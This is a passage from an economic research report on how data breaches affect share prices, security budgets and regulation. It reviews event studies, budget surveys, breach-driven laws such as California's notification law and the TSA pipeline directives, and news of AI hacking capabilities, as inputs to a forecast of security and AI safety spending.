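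Stolen data may still matter more than a temporary shutdown. The later version of the research, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020), found an average three-day fall of 0.84%. The fall was 1.09% when attackers took financial information, such as card or social security numbers, and 0.23% when they did not. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 1.8 percentage points and became statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the companies' other characteristics.

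A few very large losses account for much of the total. Data breaches in the study by Maréchal and colleagues cost an average of $1.9 billion but a median of $105 million. Among 75 attacks that Kamiya and colleagues examined because the share price had fallen, the average loss was $1.39 billion and the median $259 million. These averages reflect rare catastrophes or unusually large companies, so a board that plans around them is planning for a much larger loss than a typical breach causes.

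Smaller companies seem to lose a larger share of their value. In 2023 American regulators began requiring listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 of these filings and found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07% from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%.

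These are raw returns, so they include market-wide movements in those weeks. Fifteen companies made 33 of the 54 filings, so the sample contains fewer than 54 independent events. But a gap of almost eight percentage points is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with the difference between small and large companies in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's data.

Event studies cannot directly measure the effect of breaches on private companies, public hospitals or government agencies, which have no share price. They also miss unannounced breaches. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that disclosure rules have changed which breaches become public and how quickly, so samples from different regulatory periods are not comparable. This problem affects Block's filings, which cover only incidents that companies judged to be material.

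### Sales, pay and reputation

Investors seem to expect an attack to cost a company more than the bills that follow. In the 75 attacks after which the share price fell, shareholders lost $104 billion in total. Investigations, repairs, legal penalties and fines came to about 1% of that. But Kamiya and colleagues had cost figures for just 21 of the attacks and counted the rest as zero. For those 21, the bills were about 5% of the loss. The total loss also looks larger because it leaves out attacks after which the price rose.

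Some of the remaining loss may come from customers. Sales growth at companies that lost financial information was about 3.2 percentage points lower than at similar companies that weren't attacked, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Their credit ratings also fell by about a third of a notch. Investors may also have concluded that the company was more exposed than they had thought, the same kind of learning that raises v in Gordon and Loeb's model. They seem to have learned something about other companies in the industry too, which lost 0.37% over three days.

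After an attack, the bonus fell by 5 percentage points as a share of the chief executive's pay, and boards replaced some stock options with restricted shares, which reward risk-taking less. Boards also became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor company-wide risks explicitly. A smaller bonus gives a chief executive a personal reason to approve security spending, though it may not be a strong one, since total pay did not change significantly.

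There is conflicting evidence on how breaches affect reputation. In *Do data breaches damage reputation?*, Makridis (2021) studied 45 companies between 2002 and 2018 and found that a measure of their reputation rose by 26% to 29% after an average breach. It fell only after the largest and most prominent breaches, by 5% to 9%. In *Some News Is Good News*, an article based on an earlier version of the paper, Makridis suggests that bad publicity can help a little-known company. The earlier version found a 17% fall in brand power after the largest breaches, so the estimate is sensitive to the sample or the method.

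Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, found the opposite for ordinary breaches. After the 287 breaches they studied, consumers rated the companies' brands lower and shares fell by 1% to 1.5%. Makridis used an index of opinion among informed business decision-makers, whereas Akey and colleagues used consumer surveys, and a breach might make a company more familiar to the first group while annoying the second. Akey and colleagues have the larger sample and compare breached companies with others, so their result deserves more weight, but neither study supports predicting that an ordinary breach will ruin a brand.

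The companies also tried to repair their reputations. They became 12 percentage points more likely to discuss IT security in their annual reports, and they gave $700,000 to $1.49 million more a year to charity and $100,000 to $250,000 more to political campaigns in the next election cycle. When a breach exposed employees' records, they raised wages. Charity may win back goodwill, but it doesn't fix the security weakness, and the extra donations were many times the $62,000 a year in extra wages that Bana and colleagues estimated from job adverts.

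### News coverage and timing

Prominent coverage might deepen a loss by alerting more investors to the breach. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that shares fell 0.41% over three days after attacks reported by influential outlets and 0.05% after attacks reported only by minor ones. This gap could be chance, given the standard errors implied by their t-statistics, and the two falls were almost identical on the day of the news. In *HACKED*, Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues (2023) used the same news database to study 1,716 incidents in many countries, including privacy violations. They found initial falls of 0.22% with broad coverage and 0.19% with narrow coverage. The two comparisons differ slightly because *HACKED* counted only global outlets as broad, while Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali included national media in the influential group.

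The studies also disagree about whether first or repeat attacks cause larger losses. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies lost 0.79% after a first attack and 0.14% after a repeat. Akyildirim and colleagues found that repeat victims lost more, 0.29% against 0.16% for first-time victims, and Kamiya and colleagues found that a second attack within a year made the loss worse. The evidence is too mixed to assume that investors stop caring once a company has a record of breaches.

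Better evidence on attention comes from when companies choose to announce breaches. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, used the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how busy the news was. When the news was predictably busier by one standard deviation, companies announced 4.44% more breaches. The pattern was stronger for severe breaches and those with internal causes. The median loss to shareholders was $347 million on a day with average news and $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier.

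If companies disclose their worst breaches on busy news days, the losses on those days should be larger, so the effect of inattention may be greater than this comparison suggests. Investors might react later, in which case the company has only postponed the loss. In a Technical University of Munich press release (TUM, 2022), Schuetz argued that companies that bury the news escape public pressure to improve, and spare other companies that pressure too. This fits the hiring study by Bana and colleagues, in which breaches with a jump in news coverage led to the largest increase in cybersecurity recruitment.

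### The loss compared with a security budget

Little evidence directly compares losses with budgets. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Romanosky of more than 12,000 incidents. The median incident cost $170,000, about what a typical firm spent on IT security in a year, and the average was $6 million. A firm that expected the median incident once in 20 years would lose, on average, the equivalent of about 5% of its security budget each year, so it would have little reason to spend much more.

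Listed companies lose more per breach, but public breaches are rare. Kamiya and colleagues counted 307 attacks between 2005 and 2017, and their largest analysis covers about 54,000 company-years, which suggests that a company has roughly a 0.6% chance of an attack each year. A large, well-known company would face a higher chance. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, has a technology budget of $200 million, and spends 6% of that budget, or $12 million, on security. The table uses Gordon and Loeb's limit of 37% of the expected loss as a rough ceiling on justifiable further spending, although the limit doesn't hold for every breach function.

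| Fall in share price | Loss from one breach | Chance of a breach each year | Expected loss each year | Ceiling on further spending | Ceiling as a share of the security budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $30 million | 0.6% | $180,000 | $66,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.3% | $30 million | 5% | $1.5 million | $550,000 | 5% |
| 1.3% | $130 million | 0.6% | $780,000 | $290,000 | 2% |
| 1.3% | $130 million | 5% | $6.5 million | $2.4 million | 20% |

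A single breach costs this company's owners between two and eleven times its annual security budget, but in three of the four cases the expected loss justifies raising that budget by no more than 5%. Fear of a fall in the share price is therefore unlikely to explain a typical rise of 10% on its own. It could explain such a rise at a company that holds sensitive data and has learned from a breach that it is a likely target. A small listed company would also have a much stronger reason to spend if it faced a 7% fall in its share price, as in Block's sample.

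It is not clear that investors reward precautions once a breach has happened, and they may even penalise some companies for taking privacy seriously. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies with above-median scores for data privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more after an attack, perhaps because investors had expected better. Kamiya and colleagues found that losses were about 4 percentage points smaller where the board already paid attention to risk, but that estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

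Companies seem to lose less when they announce a breach on a busy news day. In Foerderer and Schuetz's study, a busy news day reduced the median company's loss by three-quarters. At that rate, the company in the example would avoid about $23 million of a $30 million loss, nearly twice what it spends on security in a year.

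## Measuring spending that rises without a breach

Most organisations have no public breach in a given year, and many of them raise their security budgets anyway. Some of this increase follows the growth of the business. The rest comes from news of breaches elsewhere and from managers who expect a breach of their own. A forecast of AI safety spending in a world without a salient AI incident has to start from this kind of increase.

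### Growth in ordinary years

The most useful long series comes from the annual survey by IANS and Artico Search. Neither sells security products, though both earn money from security heads and encourage them to use the results when asking for bigger budgets. IANS and Artico Search's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) gives the figures up to 2025, and Hinton's *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (2026) gives those for 2026.

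| Year | Average growth in security budgets | Share of organisations with a larger budget | Security's share of IT spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 65% | 9.9% |
| 2022 | 17% | 78% | 9.9% |
| 2023 | 6% | 63% | 11.6% |
| 2024 | 8% | 62% | 11.9% |
| 2025 | 4% | 47% | 10.9% |
| 2026 | 5% | 45% | n/a |

Security budgets grew by an average of about 9% a year over the whole period but only about 6% a year after 2022. IANS and Artico Search attribute the early boom to government stimulus and the recovery from the pandemic, and the slowdown to inflation, higher interest rates and uncertainty. Between 2022 and 2023 the weaker economy took 11 percentage points off average growth, about as much as a public breach probably adds to one company's budget. Every year in the series had major breaches, so it slightly overstates growth without incidents. A reasonable baseline for a year without an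 economic boom is 5% growth, with a range of 4% to 8%.

Most organisations' security budgets grew by less than the average. In 2026 the median budget did not grow, and 10% of security heads had to make cuts. Budgets grew by 14% at companies backed by venture capital and by 1% at government bodies and non-profits. According to *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026), the survey report identified ownership and financial performance as the two most important organisational factors.

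Security's share of IT spending fell in 2025 although security budgets were still growing. The figures imply that IT budgets grew by about 14% that year, but this estimate is rough because the averages come from a changing group of respondents. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) also reports a falling share at companies with revenue above $1 billion. AI and other infrastructure were taking a disproportionate part of the new money.

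Security's share of the IT budget is not comparable across surveys. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that security averaged 5.8% of the IT budget in 2025 among surveyed retail and hospitality companies, about half the IANS figure. In the same survey, IT was 3.9% of revenue and security was 0.75%, which would make security 19% of the IT budget. The discrepancy could come from a few companies with extreme ratios or from different respondents answering each question.

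Security spending grows faster in sales forecasts than in company budgets. Perini and Soltysik (2026), of the market research firm IDC, forecast that global security spending would rise by 11.8% in 2026, to $308 billion. Part of the gap may come from a shift towards software, since market forecasts count what vendors sell but not the wages of a company's own staff. In the IANS survey, software rose from 29% of the average budget to 35%. In a budget that grew from $100 to $105, software spending would have risen from $29 to about $37, while pay stayed at about $39. Excluding the separate AI category that the survey introduced in 2026, software spending would still have grown by about 16%.

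Surveys by companies that sell security products or advice report budget increases far more often than the IANS survey, in which only 45% of respondents got one. KPMG found that 98% of more than 300 senior leaders had increased their budgets in the previous 12 months. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey for the security company Exabeam in which 95% of organisations planned an increase for 2026. The samples differ, but a forecaster who treated the vendors' figures as normal would expect far too much growth.

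### Breaches at other companies

In 2023, IANS and Artico Search asked the 63% of security heads whose budgets had grown what the main reason was. The table shows five of the eight answers in their *2023 Security Budget Benchmark Summary Report*. The last two columns are calculated from the sample of 550.

| Main reason | Share of those with increases | Average increase | Approximate respondents | Contribution to average growth |
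|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine annual change | 20% | 7% | 69 | 0.9 points |
| Increased risk | 17% | 11% | 59 | 1.2 points |
| Change in risk appetite | 8% | 22% | 28 | 1.1 points |
| Major industry disruption, such as publicised breaches | 8% | 27% | 28 | 1.4 points |
| Breach or incident at the company | 2% | 18% | 7 | 0.2 points |

Disruption in the industry added about six times as much to average budget growth as the respondents' own breaches, mainly because many more companies hear about a breach than suffer one. These figures include the whole increase after each event, as if the event had caused all of it. If budgets would have risen by a routine 7% anyway, the additional increase was 20 percentage points after an industry disruption and 11 after a company's own breach. The 11-point estimate is close to the 10% estimated from products and hiring, but it is based on about seven people.

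Most respondents who cited an industry disruption worked in healthcare, which had suffered several large attacks. Yet healthcare was among the sectors with the lowest budget growth that year. About 105 respondents, or 19% of the sample, worked in healthcare, so at least 70% of healthcare respondents did not give the disruption as their main reason. A wave of attacks can therefore lead to large increases at some companies without raising budget growth across the whole sector.

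Hinton reports that by 2026 only 3% of security heads with growing budgets cited a major breach in their industry as a reason. The survey question had probably changed, since 48% cited increased risk, up from 17% in 2023. Even so, there is no sign that breaches at other organizations drive much budget growth every year.

Companies also prepare for a breach by saving money. Garg (2020), in *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, studied attacks on listed companies between 2005 and 2017. Attacked companies increased their cash from 23% to 26.87% of assets, and the build-up continued for up to three years. Companies similar to the attacked company, its suppliers, and companies headquartered within 100 miles of it also built up cash.

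For a company with $10 billion in assets, a rise in cash like the attacked companies' would be $387 million, far more than any plausible increase in its security budget. But the company is holding this money rather than spending it, and cash holdings can pay for repairs but can't keep an intruder out. Companies in general were also accumulating cash over this period, so some of the rise from 23% may reflect that trend.

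The three groups probably had different reasons for reacting. A company in the same industry may have the same weakness as the breached company, while a supplier may fear losing orders from its customer. A neighbour may have neither problem, so its reaction looks more like alarm than learning, unless something in the local economy affected both it and the breached company.

Garg also gives an example that involves security spending itself. In September 2017 the credit reporting agency Equifax announced a breach that may have exposed the data of more than 140 million Americans. The chief executive of Fair Isaac, a credit scoring company, said the breach had not compromised his company's operations but had prompted it to hire a new chief information officer and invest more in cybersecurity. One executive's account shows that a breach can lead another company in the same business to spend more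 on security, but not how often this happens.

Companies may also copy one another's budgets without learning anything about the risk, which economists call herding. The surveys give them the figures to do this. Most security heads compare their share of the IT budget with other companies', and IANS and Artico Search suggest that they warn their employers about falling behind.

If companies copied the industry's average security budget, the response to a breach would spread only weakly. Suppose that 100 similar companies spend 10% of their IT budgets on security, and five of them raise that spending by 27% after a breach in the industry. The average share rises to 10.135%. If the other 95 companies close half the gap to the new average, their security spending rises by about 0.7%. Finance directors can also use the comparison to refuse an increase, especially when the median increase is zero.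 Budgets that move together do not prove that companies copy each other, because the companies face the same economy.

### Precautions and insurance

Some managers act on their own assessment of the risk before any attack. *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) studied large and medium-sized American listed companies, using security ratings from 2022 and 2023 and older breach records. Managers who faced higher risk improved their defences, bought insurance, held more cash or combined these measures. Only better defences belong in a security budget, so a company can respond to higher risk without raising its security spending.

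Insurance can even reduce security spending. Target's breach initially cost it $252 million, of which insurers paid $90 million, or 36%. In Gordon and Loeb's model, that much insurance would cut L, the firm's loss from a breach, by 36%. For the firm in the earlier example, with v at 0.2 and L at $5 million, the best further spending falls from $216,000 to $154,000. An insurer could prevent this by charging less to companies with better defences, but it would need to be able to identify them.

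Oyima-Antseleve's results are consistent with insurance replacing some defence. At the lower end of the spending range, uninsured companies spent more when their risk was higher, but insured companies did not spend significantly more. However, companies rarely disclose their IT spending, so the study used research costs and general selling and administrative costs instead. By this measure, a company that hired more salespeople would appear to have spent more on security. Insured companies also suffered more attacks, perhaps because they took less care, or perhaps because riskier companies were keener to buy insurance.

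Insurance did not fully replace cash. Insured companies held less cash overall, by about 5% of assets, but those at higher risk held more than other insured companies. They had some reason to be cautious, since insurers at first rejected a $1.4 billion claim from the drug company Merck after the NotPetya cyberattack, arguing that the attack was an act of war.

The security ratings also suggest that many companies fail to act in time. Risk scores worsened over roughly the nine months before a breach, as hackers became more active and companies fell behind with software updates. This sample gives a biased picture of how companies respond to danger, because those that fixed their weaknesses may have avoided a breach and so been left out.

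### Mythos and the attacks of autumn 2026

In spring 2026, news about the hacking abilities of AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos warned almost every organisation at once. IBM reported that 85% of organisations planned to increase security spending after learning of these abilities, compared with 64% after a breach. IBM concluded that organisations were starting to act on future risk instead of waiting for an incident.

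The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because every organisation in the May survey had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so none had only received a warning. Some may have been planning to spend more because of the breach alone, or because of both the breach and the news.

It is also unclear which organisations the 85% describes. Of the 602 in the original research, 456 answered the follow-on survey, and 356 of those knew about models such as Mythos. Cybersecurity Dive described the figure as a share of breached organisations. If the base was all 456, about 388 planned an increase, and at least 32 of them were reacting to news they had not heard, unless the survey itself told them. If the base was the 356, about 303 planned an increase. Assuming none of the organisations unaware of the news planned one, that is 66% of everyone who answered, almost the same as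 the 64% after a breach. The true share is probably higher, but the 146 organisations that did not answer may have been less worried.

The 85% figure is also not unusually high for a survey of plans. The Exabeam survey found 95% in February, before the news about Mythos. In March, more than 80% of about 300 security leaders told BCG they were continuing to increase budgets into 2027. A better test would have asked the same organisations the same question before and after the news, included some that had never had a breach, and checked their budgets a year later.

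Actual budgets show little sign of a jump so far. Average budget growth in the IANS figures rose only from 4% in 2025 to 5% in 2026, though many organisations would have set their 2026 budgets before they heard of Mythos. In Canada, The Datatech Times' *CIRA survey* (2026) reported that three-quarters of organisations had increased security spending in 2026. This figure is for money spent, but without a comparison group it does not show why spending rose.

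There is better evidence that AI changed how the money was spent. In the IANS survey, 69% of security heads chose AI as a priority for additional funding, more than chose anything else. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reported that large companies had significantly raised planned spending on monitoring employees' use of AI and on AI models that find vulnerabilities. McKinsey cites a projection that total budgets will grow by only about 2.5% a year over three years, while the share spent on AI agents more than triples to 15%. Fear of attack only partly explains the change, because security heads have also used their employers' enthusiasm for AI to win security funding.

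The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 could have a stronger effect, since it harmed some organisations and showed others what might happen to them. But it came too late to affect most 2026 budgets. The Canadian results appeared on 7 October, before most of the season's attacks. In December, Business Standard's *Indian enterprises expect cybersecurity budgets to rise in FY27* (2026) reported that about 96% of Indian security and finance executives expected budget increases as AI-powered attacks grew more sophisticated. Vendors' surveys had found similar shares before the autumn, so the 96% figure is not evidence of a new response.

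Warnings may work better when they are specific, credible and aimed at the listener. In the 2023 survey, security heads who cited industry disruptions such as publicised breaches had budget increases of 27%, compared with 11% for those who cited increased risk in general. But a breach at a similar company has all three qualities, so we can't tell from the survey which of them matters. The three qualities don't seem strictly necessary, since Garg found that even neighbouring companies built up cash. They aren't always enough either. Hackers' growing interest in a particular company is about as specific as a warning can be, yet the companies that later suffered breaches were falling behind with their updates.

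The 2027 budgets will be a better test. Average growth of 10% or more, outside the range of the previous four years, would be strong evidence of a response unless the economy had also boomed. A reasonable forecast is 7%, with five points of baseline growth and two points due to Mythos and the autumn attacks. Growth would rise by those two points if only one organisation in ten responded as strongly as the security heads who cited industry disruptions in 2023.

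## Tracing how breaches change law and law changes spending

A breach at one company can raise security budgets across an industry by changing the law. Legislators or regulators first have to respond with a rule, and companies then have to spend more because of it. The table covers the first step in the best-known American cases. The lag runs from the day the public or the victims heard of the breach to the day officials adopted the rule.

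| Breach | Response | Lag | What existed beforehand | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California state data centre, 2002 | State breach notification law | 4 months | A pending bill | In force, and copied by every state |
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | Executive Order 14028 | 5 months | Federal security standards and advice | Partly withdrawn |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Two pipeline security directives | 3 weeks and 10 weeks | Voluntary guidelines | Renewed in a looser form |
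| SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline | Federal incident-reporting law, March 2022 | 10 months after Colonial | Voluntary reporting | Detailed rule unfinished in late September |
| No single breach | Disclosure rule for listed companies, July 2023 | 31 months after SolarWinds | Guidance from 2011 and 2018 | Banking groups have asked for its repeal |

### From a breach to a rule

California passed its breach notification law after an attack on its own government. In April 2002 an intruder broke into a state data centre that held payroll records on all 265,000 state employees. *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner, 2003) reports that staff found the breach on 7 May and told employees on 21 May. The server was outside the firewall and lacked a patch that would have stopped the attack. Legislators were among the victims. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386*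 (2002) requires anyone doing business in the state to tell residents when an unauthorised person has probably obtained their unencrypted personal data. The bill passed by 78 votes to none, and the governor signed it on 25 September.

Accounts differ on how much of the law predated the breach. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, writes that the notification bill was already before the legislature. Skinner writes that Senator Steve Peace reworked an existing bill after the attack. The duty to notify was in the bill by 14 June, when the Investment Company Institute (2002), a trade body for investment funds, wrote to Peace to oppose it. Joe Simitian, who sponsored a twin bill, had held hearings and consulted a law professor before proposing his, according to IAPP's *California Sen. Joe Simitian hopes others pick up the privacy torch* (2012).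 The breach probably made the legislation more urgent and won it votes, but shaped only some of its content.

No other state had a similar law in force until 2005. That February, the data broker ChoicePoint told Californians, as California's law required, that criminals had obtained their records. The news spread, and other states began passing similar laws. The last two, Alabama and South Dakota, did so in 2018. California's law had made public breaches that companies could once have hidden, and those breaches helped produce more laws.

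The federal government responded almost as quickly to the SolarWinds breach, but more narrowly. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company and used it to enter several federal agencies. An executive order from President Biden told agencies to adopt protections such as encryption and two-step logins, and set security conditions for companies that sell them software. He signed it five days after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, but officials had been drafting it since at least March, so that attack cannot explain most of its content. A president can give such orders without Congress, which made the response fast but limited it to the government and its suppliers.

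The Colonial attack shut down a major fuel pipeline for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for airport checks, also regulates pipelines, and it can issue emergency directives without notice or public comment, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Within three weeks of the attack, its first directive made some existing advice mandatory. Operators had to report incidents, appoint a security coordinator and compare their practices with recommendations TSA had already published. The second directive, in July 2021, required specific protections, a plan for responding to attacks and a yearly review by outsiders.

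The disclosure rule for listed companies has a weaker connection to any breach. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had told companies in 2011 and 2018 how their existing duties applied to cyberattacks. It proposed a binding rule in March 2022 and adopted it in July 2023. Companies must report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Block used these filings to study share prices. SolarWinds probably added to the pressure for the rule, but the SEC had been moving towards it for a decade.

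### Breaches without laws, and rules that did not last

Even after the Equifax breach, the United States still had no general federal notification law in 2019, according to Murciano-Goroff. Congress did make credit freezes free for consumers, which limits the harm from stolen data but doesn't require anyone to protect it.

Even a law that passes quickly may take years to bind anyone. The reporting law of 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes the detailed rule. CISA missed its legal deadline and then aimed for September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). On 28 September, more than five years after the Colonial attack, *US: Critical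 Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) still reported that the rule should move forward soon.

Officials have since weakened or withdrawn several of the faster measures:

- **Pipelines.** Industry groups complained that TSA's rules ignored differences between pipelines, as ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators* reported. In 2022 TSA rewrote the July 2021 directive to be, in the words of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), "more performance-based and less prescriptive". That may have improved it, since operators could choose protections that suited their equipment.
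- **Federal software suppliers.** The White House budget office withdrew its standard security declaration for suppliers in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what to ask for. A year earlier DHS had dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which Biden's order had created to investigate major attacks.
- **Phone companies.** After Chinese hackers entered American phone networks in the campaign known as Salt Typhoon, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that carriers had a legal duty to secure their systems. Under new leadership, it reversed the ruling that November.
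- **Water.** The Environmental Protection Agency told states in March 2023 to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two industry associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction in October.

Hackers then attacked the water sector in summer 2026. In September the White House presented a partnership in Texas as the national model, Geller (2026) reported in *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint*. Meanwhile, CISA was cutting services that support critical infrastructure, according to Alger (2026) in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*.

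A rule can also stay in force without being followed. Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that government auditors found federal agencies had not taken required steps to protect the computers that control physical equipment.

Complying with the pipeline directives still takes operators time. In a notice seeking to renew the paperwork for three more years, TSA estimated that it would take 100 respondents a total of 80,231 hours a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*. That is about 800 hours each, or nearly five months of one person's working time, and it excludes any spending on protection.

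### From a rule to a budget

Murciano-Goroff measured the effect of California's law by looking at how promptly companies updated the software that runs their websites. The Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, had recorded which version each site was using, so he could calculate the software's age. He compared companies in California with companies elsewhere. He included only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants and nursing homes, so that those outside California would hold data on few Californians.

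The law made companies' Apache software about 10 to 15 days newer, a change of 1.7% to 2.7% against an average age of roughly 18 to 19 months. Apache updates were free, so the measure reflects staff time and care more than money. Companies using Microsoft's rival product showed no significant change, but the data covered only its major versions.

Murciano-Goroff also reports a much stronger response from companies with more than 250 employees, but the published figures cannot all be right. They imply that software became 0.49 months newer at smaller companies and 1.53 months newer at larger ones, yet only 0.33 months newer on average, when the average should fall between the two. Reversing the sign of the extra effect for large companies would make the numbers consistent, but it would also mean that large companies' software became older.

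The gain in protection was probably tiny. In a separate analysis of later years, the odds of a publicised hack rose with the logarithm of the software's age, with a coefficient of 0.17, so software that is 2.7% newer would lower the odds by about 0.5%. A warning may have had more effect than the law. In July 2002 the announcement of a flaw in Apache led so many companies to update at once that Murciano-Goroff had to exclude the earlier months. Companies do not reliably react this way, though. Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo later found that news of fixes for severe flaws does not prompt companies to install them.

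One reason for the weak response may be that customers seldom punish a breached company. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) examined sales at 302 Home Depot stores around September 2014, when customers learned that thieves had stolen 56 million card numbers from the retailer. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 that were farther away, assuming that angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. They found no loss of sales, but the data are consistent with anything from a 16% fall to a 19% rise. The range for the number of visits is narrower, from a 5% fall to a 7% rise, so a modest loss of customers is possible but a mass departure is unlikely.

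Notification laws seem to have worried finance directors. Boasiako and Keefe found in *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* (2021) that the laws led companies to hold more cash, as attacked companies in Garg's study had done.

Large fines are more strongly associated with spending. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, by Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, studied two British reforms. From 2015 the data protection regulator no longer had to prove substantial damage or distress before issuing certain fines. In 2018 the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The paper used more than 5,000 of the regulator's actions to identify the industries the regulator dealt with most, and compared job adverts in those industries with adverts in other industries in the same local area.

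In the exposed industries, the share of job adverts asking for cybersecurity skills rose relative to other industries, by 26% between 2016 and 2018 and by up to 52% in 2019 and 2020. A 52% rise would take a share from 1% to 1.52%. Under Gordon and Loeb's formula, the firm in the earlier worked example should increase its further spending by 52% if its potential loss rises from $5 million to about $9.2 million.

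The British estimate could still be too high. The industries that the regulator pursues tend to hold a lot of personal data, and criminals may have become more interested in them over the same years. Koutroumpis and colleagues found the increase among data-intensive companies and no significant change among the rest, but either fines or growing criminal interest would produce that pattern. The 2018 law also imposed many duties besides security. The reforms also lowered the rate at which new companies entered the exposed industries by up to 12% and raised the rate at which companies left by up to 13%.

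Even when heavily discounted, the British response is bigger than the 11% rise in cybersecurity adverts that Bana and colleagues found after a company's own breach. It also extended to companies that had never been breached.

### Whether the spending protects anyone

Notification laws could reduce harm without changing any company's security, because people who learn that their data was exposed can cancel cards and watch their accounts. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared reports of identity theft across American states as the laws spread. According to Murciano-Goroff, the published version found an average fall of 6.1%. An earlier version found only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

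A 6.1% fall in identity theft would be considerable, because breaches caused at most 35% of the thefts whose origin was known. If thefts of unknown origin had similar causes, and the laws affected only thefts caused by breaches, the laws would have prevented about one in six of those. The gap between the two versions is a reason to treat this estimate cautiously.

It is unclear whether the laws also made breaches rarer. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a significant reduction, and finds that companies under the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and repair weak IT controls. Hydari and colleagues, however, consider the question far from settled. An average across states may also hide differences between strong and weak laws. Kesari points out in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that states differ in who must receive a notice,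 who can enforce the law and how likely harm must be before the law applies.

It is hard to show that security spending of any kind prevents attacks, because companies buy protection after an attack and the most likely targets buy the most. As a result, the best-protected companies often have more incidents in raw data. Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using an Israeli government survey from 2020 and 2021. They studied 993 companies that knew of official security guidance issued in 2017, and 384 of these said they had implemented it fully.

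Their method, instrumental variables, uses a company's answer about the guidance to predict its precautions, then tests whether the predicted precautions reduce incidents. After allowing for size and industry, the full implementers were about 15 percentage points more likely to have all six basic precautions, such as two-step logins and up-to-date software. In the past year, 42% of them had handled an attack, compared with 49% of the other companies. If the precautions explain that whole seven-point gap, they must be very effective, because the full implementers were only about 15 points more likely to have them all. Gandal and colleagues estimate that adopting all six cuts the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the companies most at risk.

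That is probably too optimistic. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and assume that vigilance reduces incidents only through the precautions they measured. But a vigilant company may also train its staff better and notice problems sooner. The result has a p-value of 0.09, and the study counts failed attacks as incidents. The companies also weren't forced to follow the guidance, since more than half of those that knew of it had implemented it only partly or not at all. The study therefore supports the view that basic precautions work when a company chooses to take them, but it doesn't show whether they work when a regulator requires them.

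Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, modelled how long American hospitals went before their next breach. Hospitals that had invested in security before suffering a breach were less likely to have a later one than hospitals that invested afterwards. This benefit was smaller when an outside requirement had prompted the investment. The timing of the investment may not explain the whole difference between the two groups, because a hospital that has already been breached may be an easier target whatever it buys.

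A mandated product may also protect less because staff don't use it properly. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals with more security products had more breaches, and that the products helped only where hospitals had built them into their daily work rather than adopting them symbolically. This distinction is plausible, but they inferred it from the hospitals' characteristics and did not observe how staff used the products.

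Companies also tend to buy what a law rewards. California's law exempts encrypted data, and many other states copied the exemption. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found that hospitals in states with such exemptions encrypted more. It found no evidence that encryption, which does little against an employee who has the password, reduced publicised data losses.

### The probability, lag and strength of a legal response

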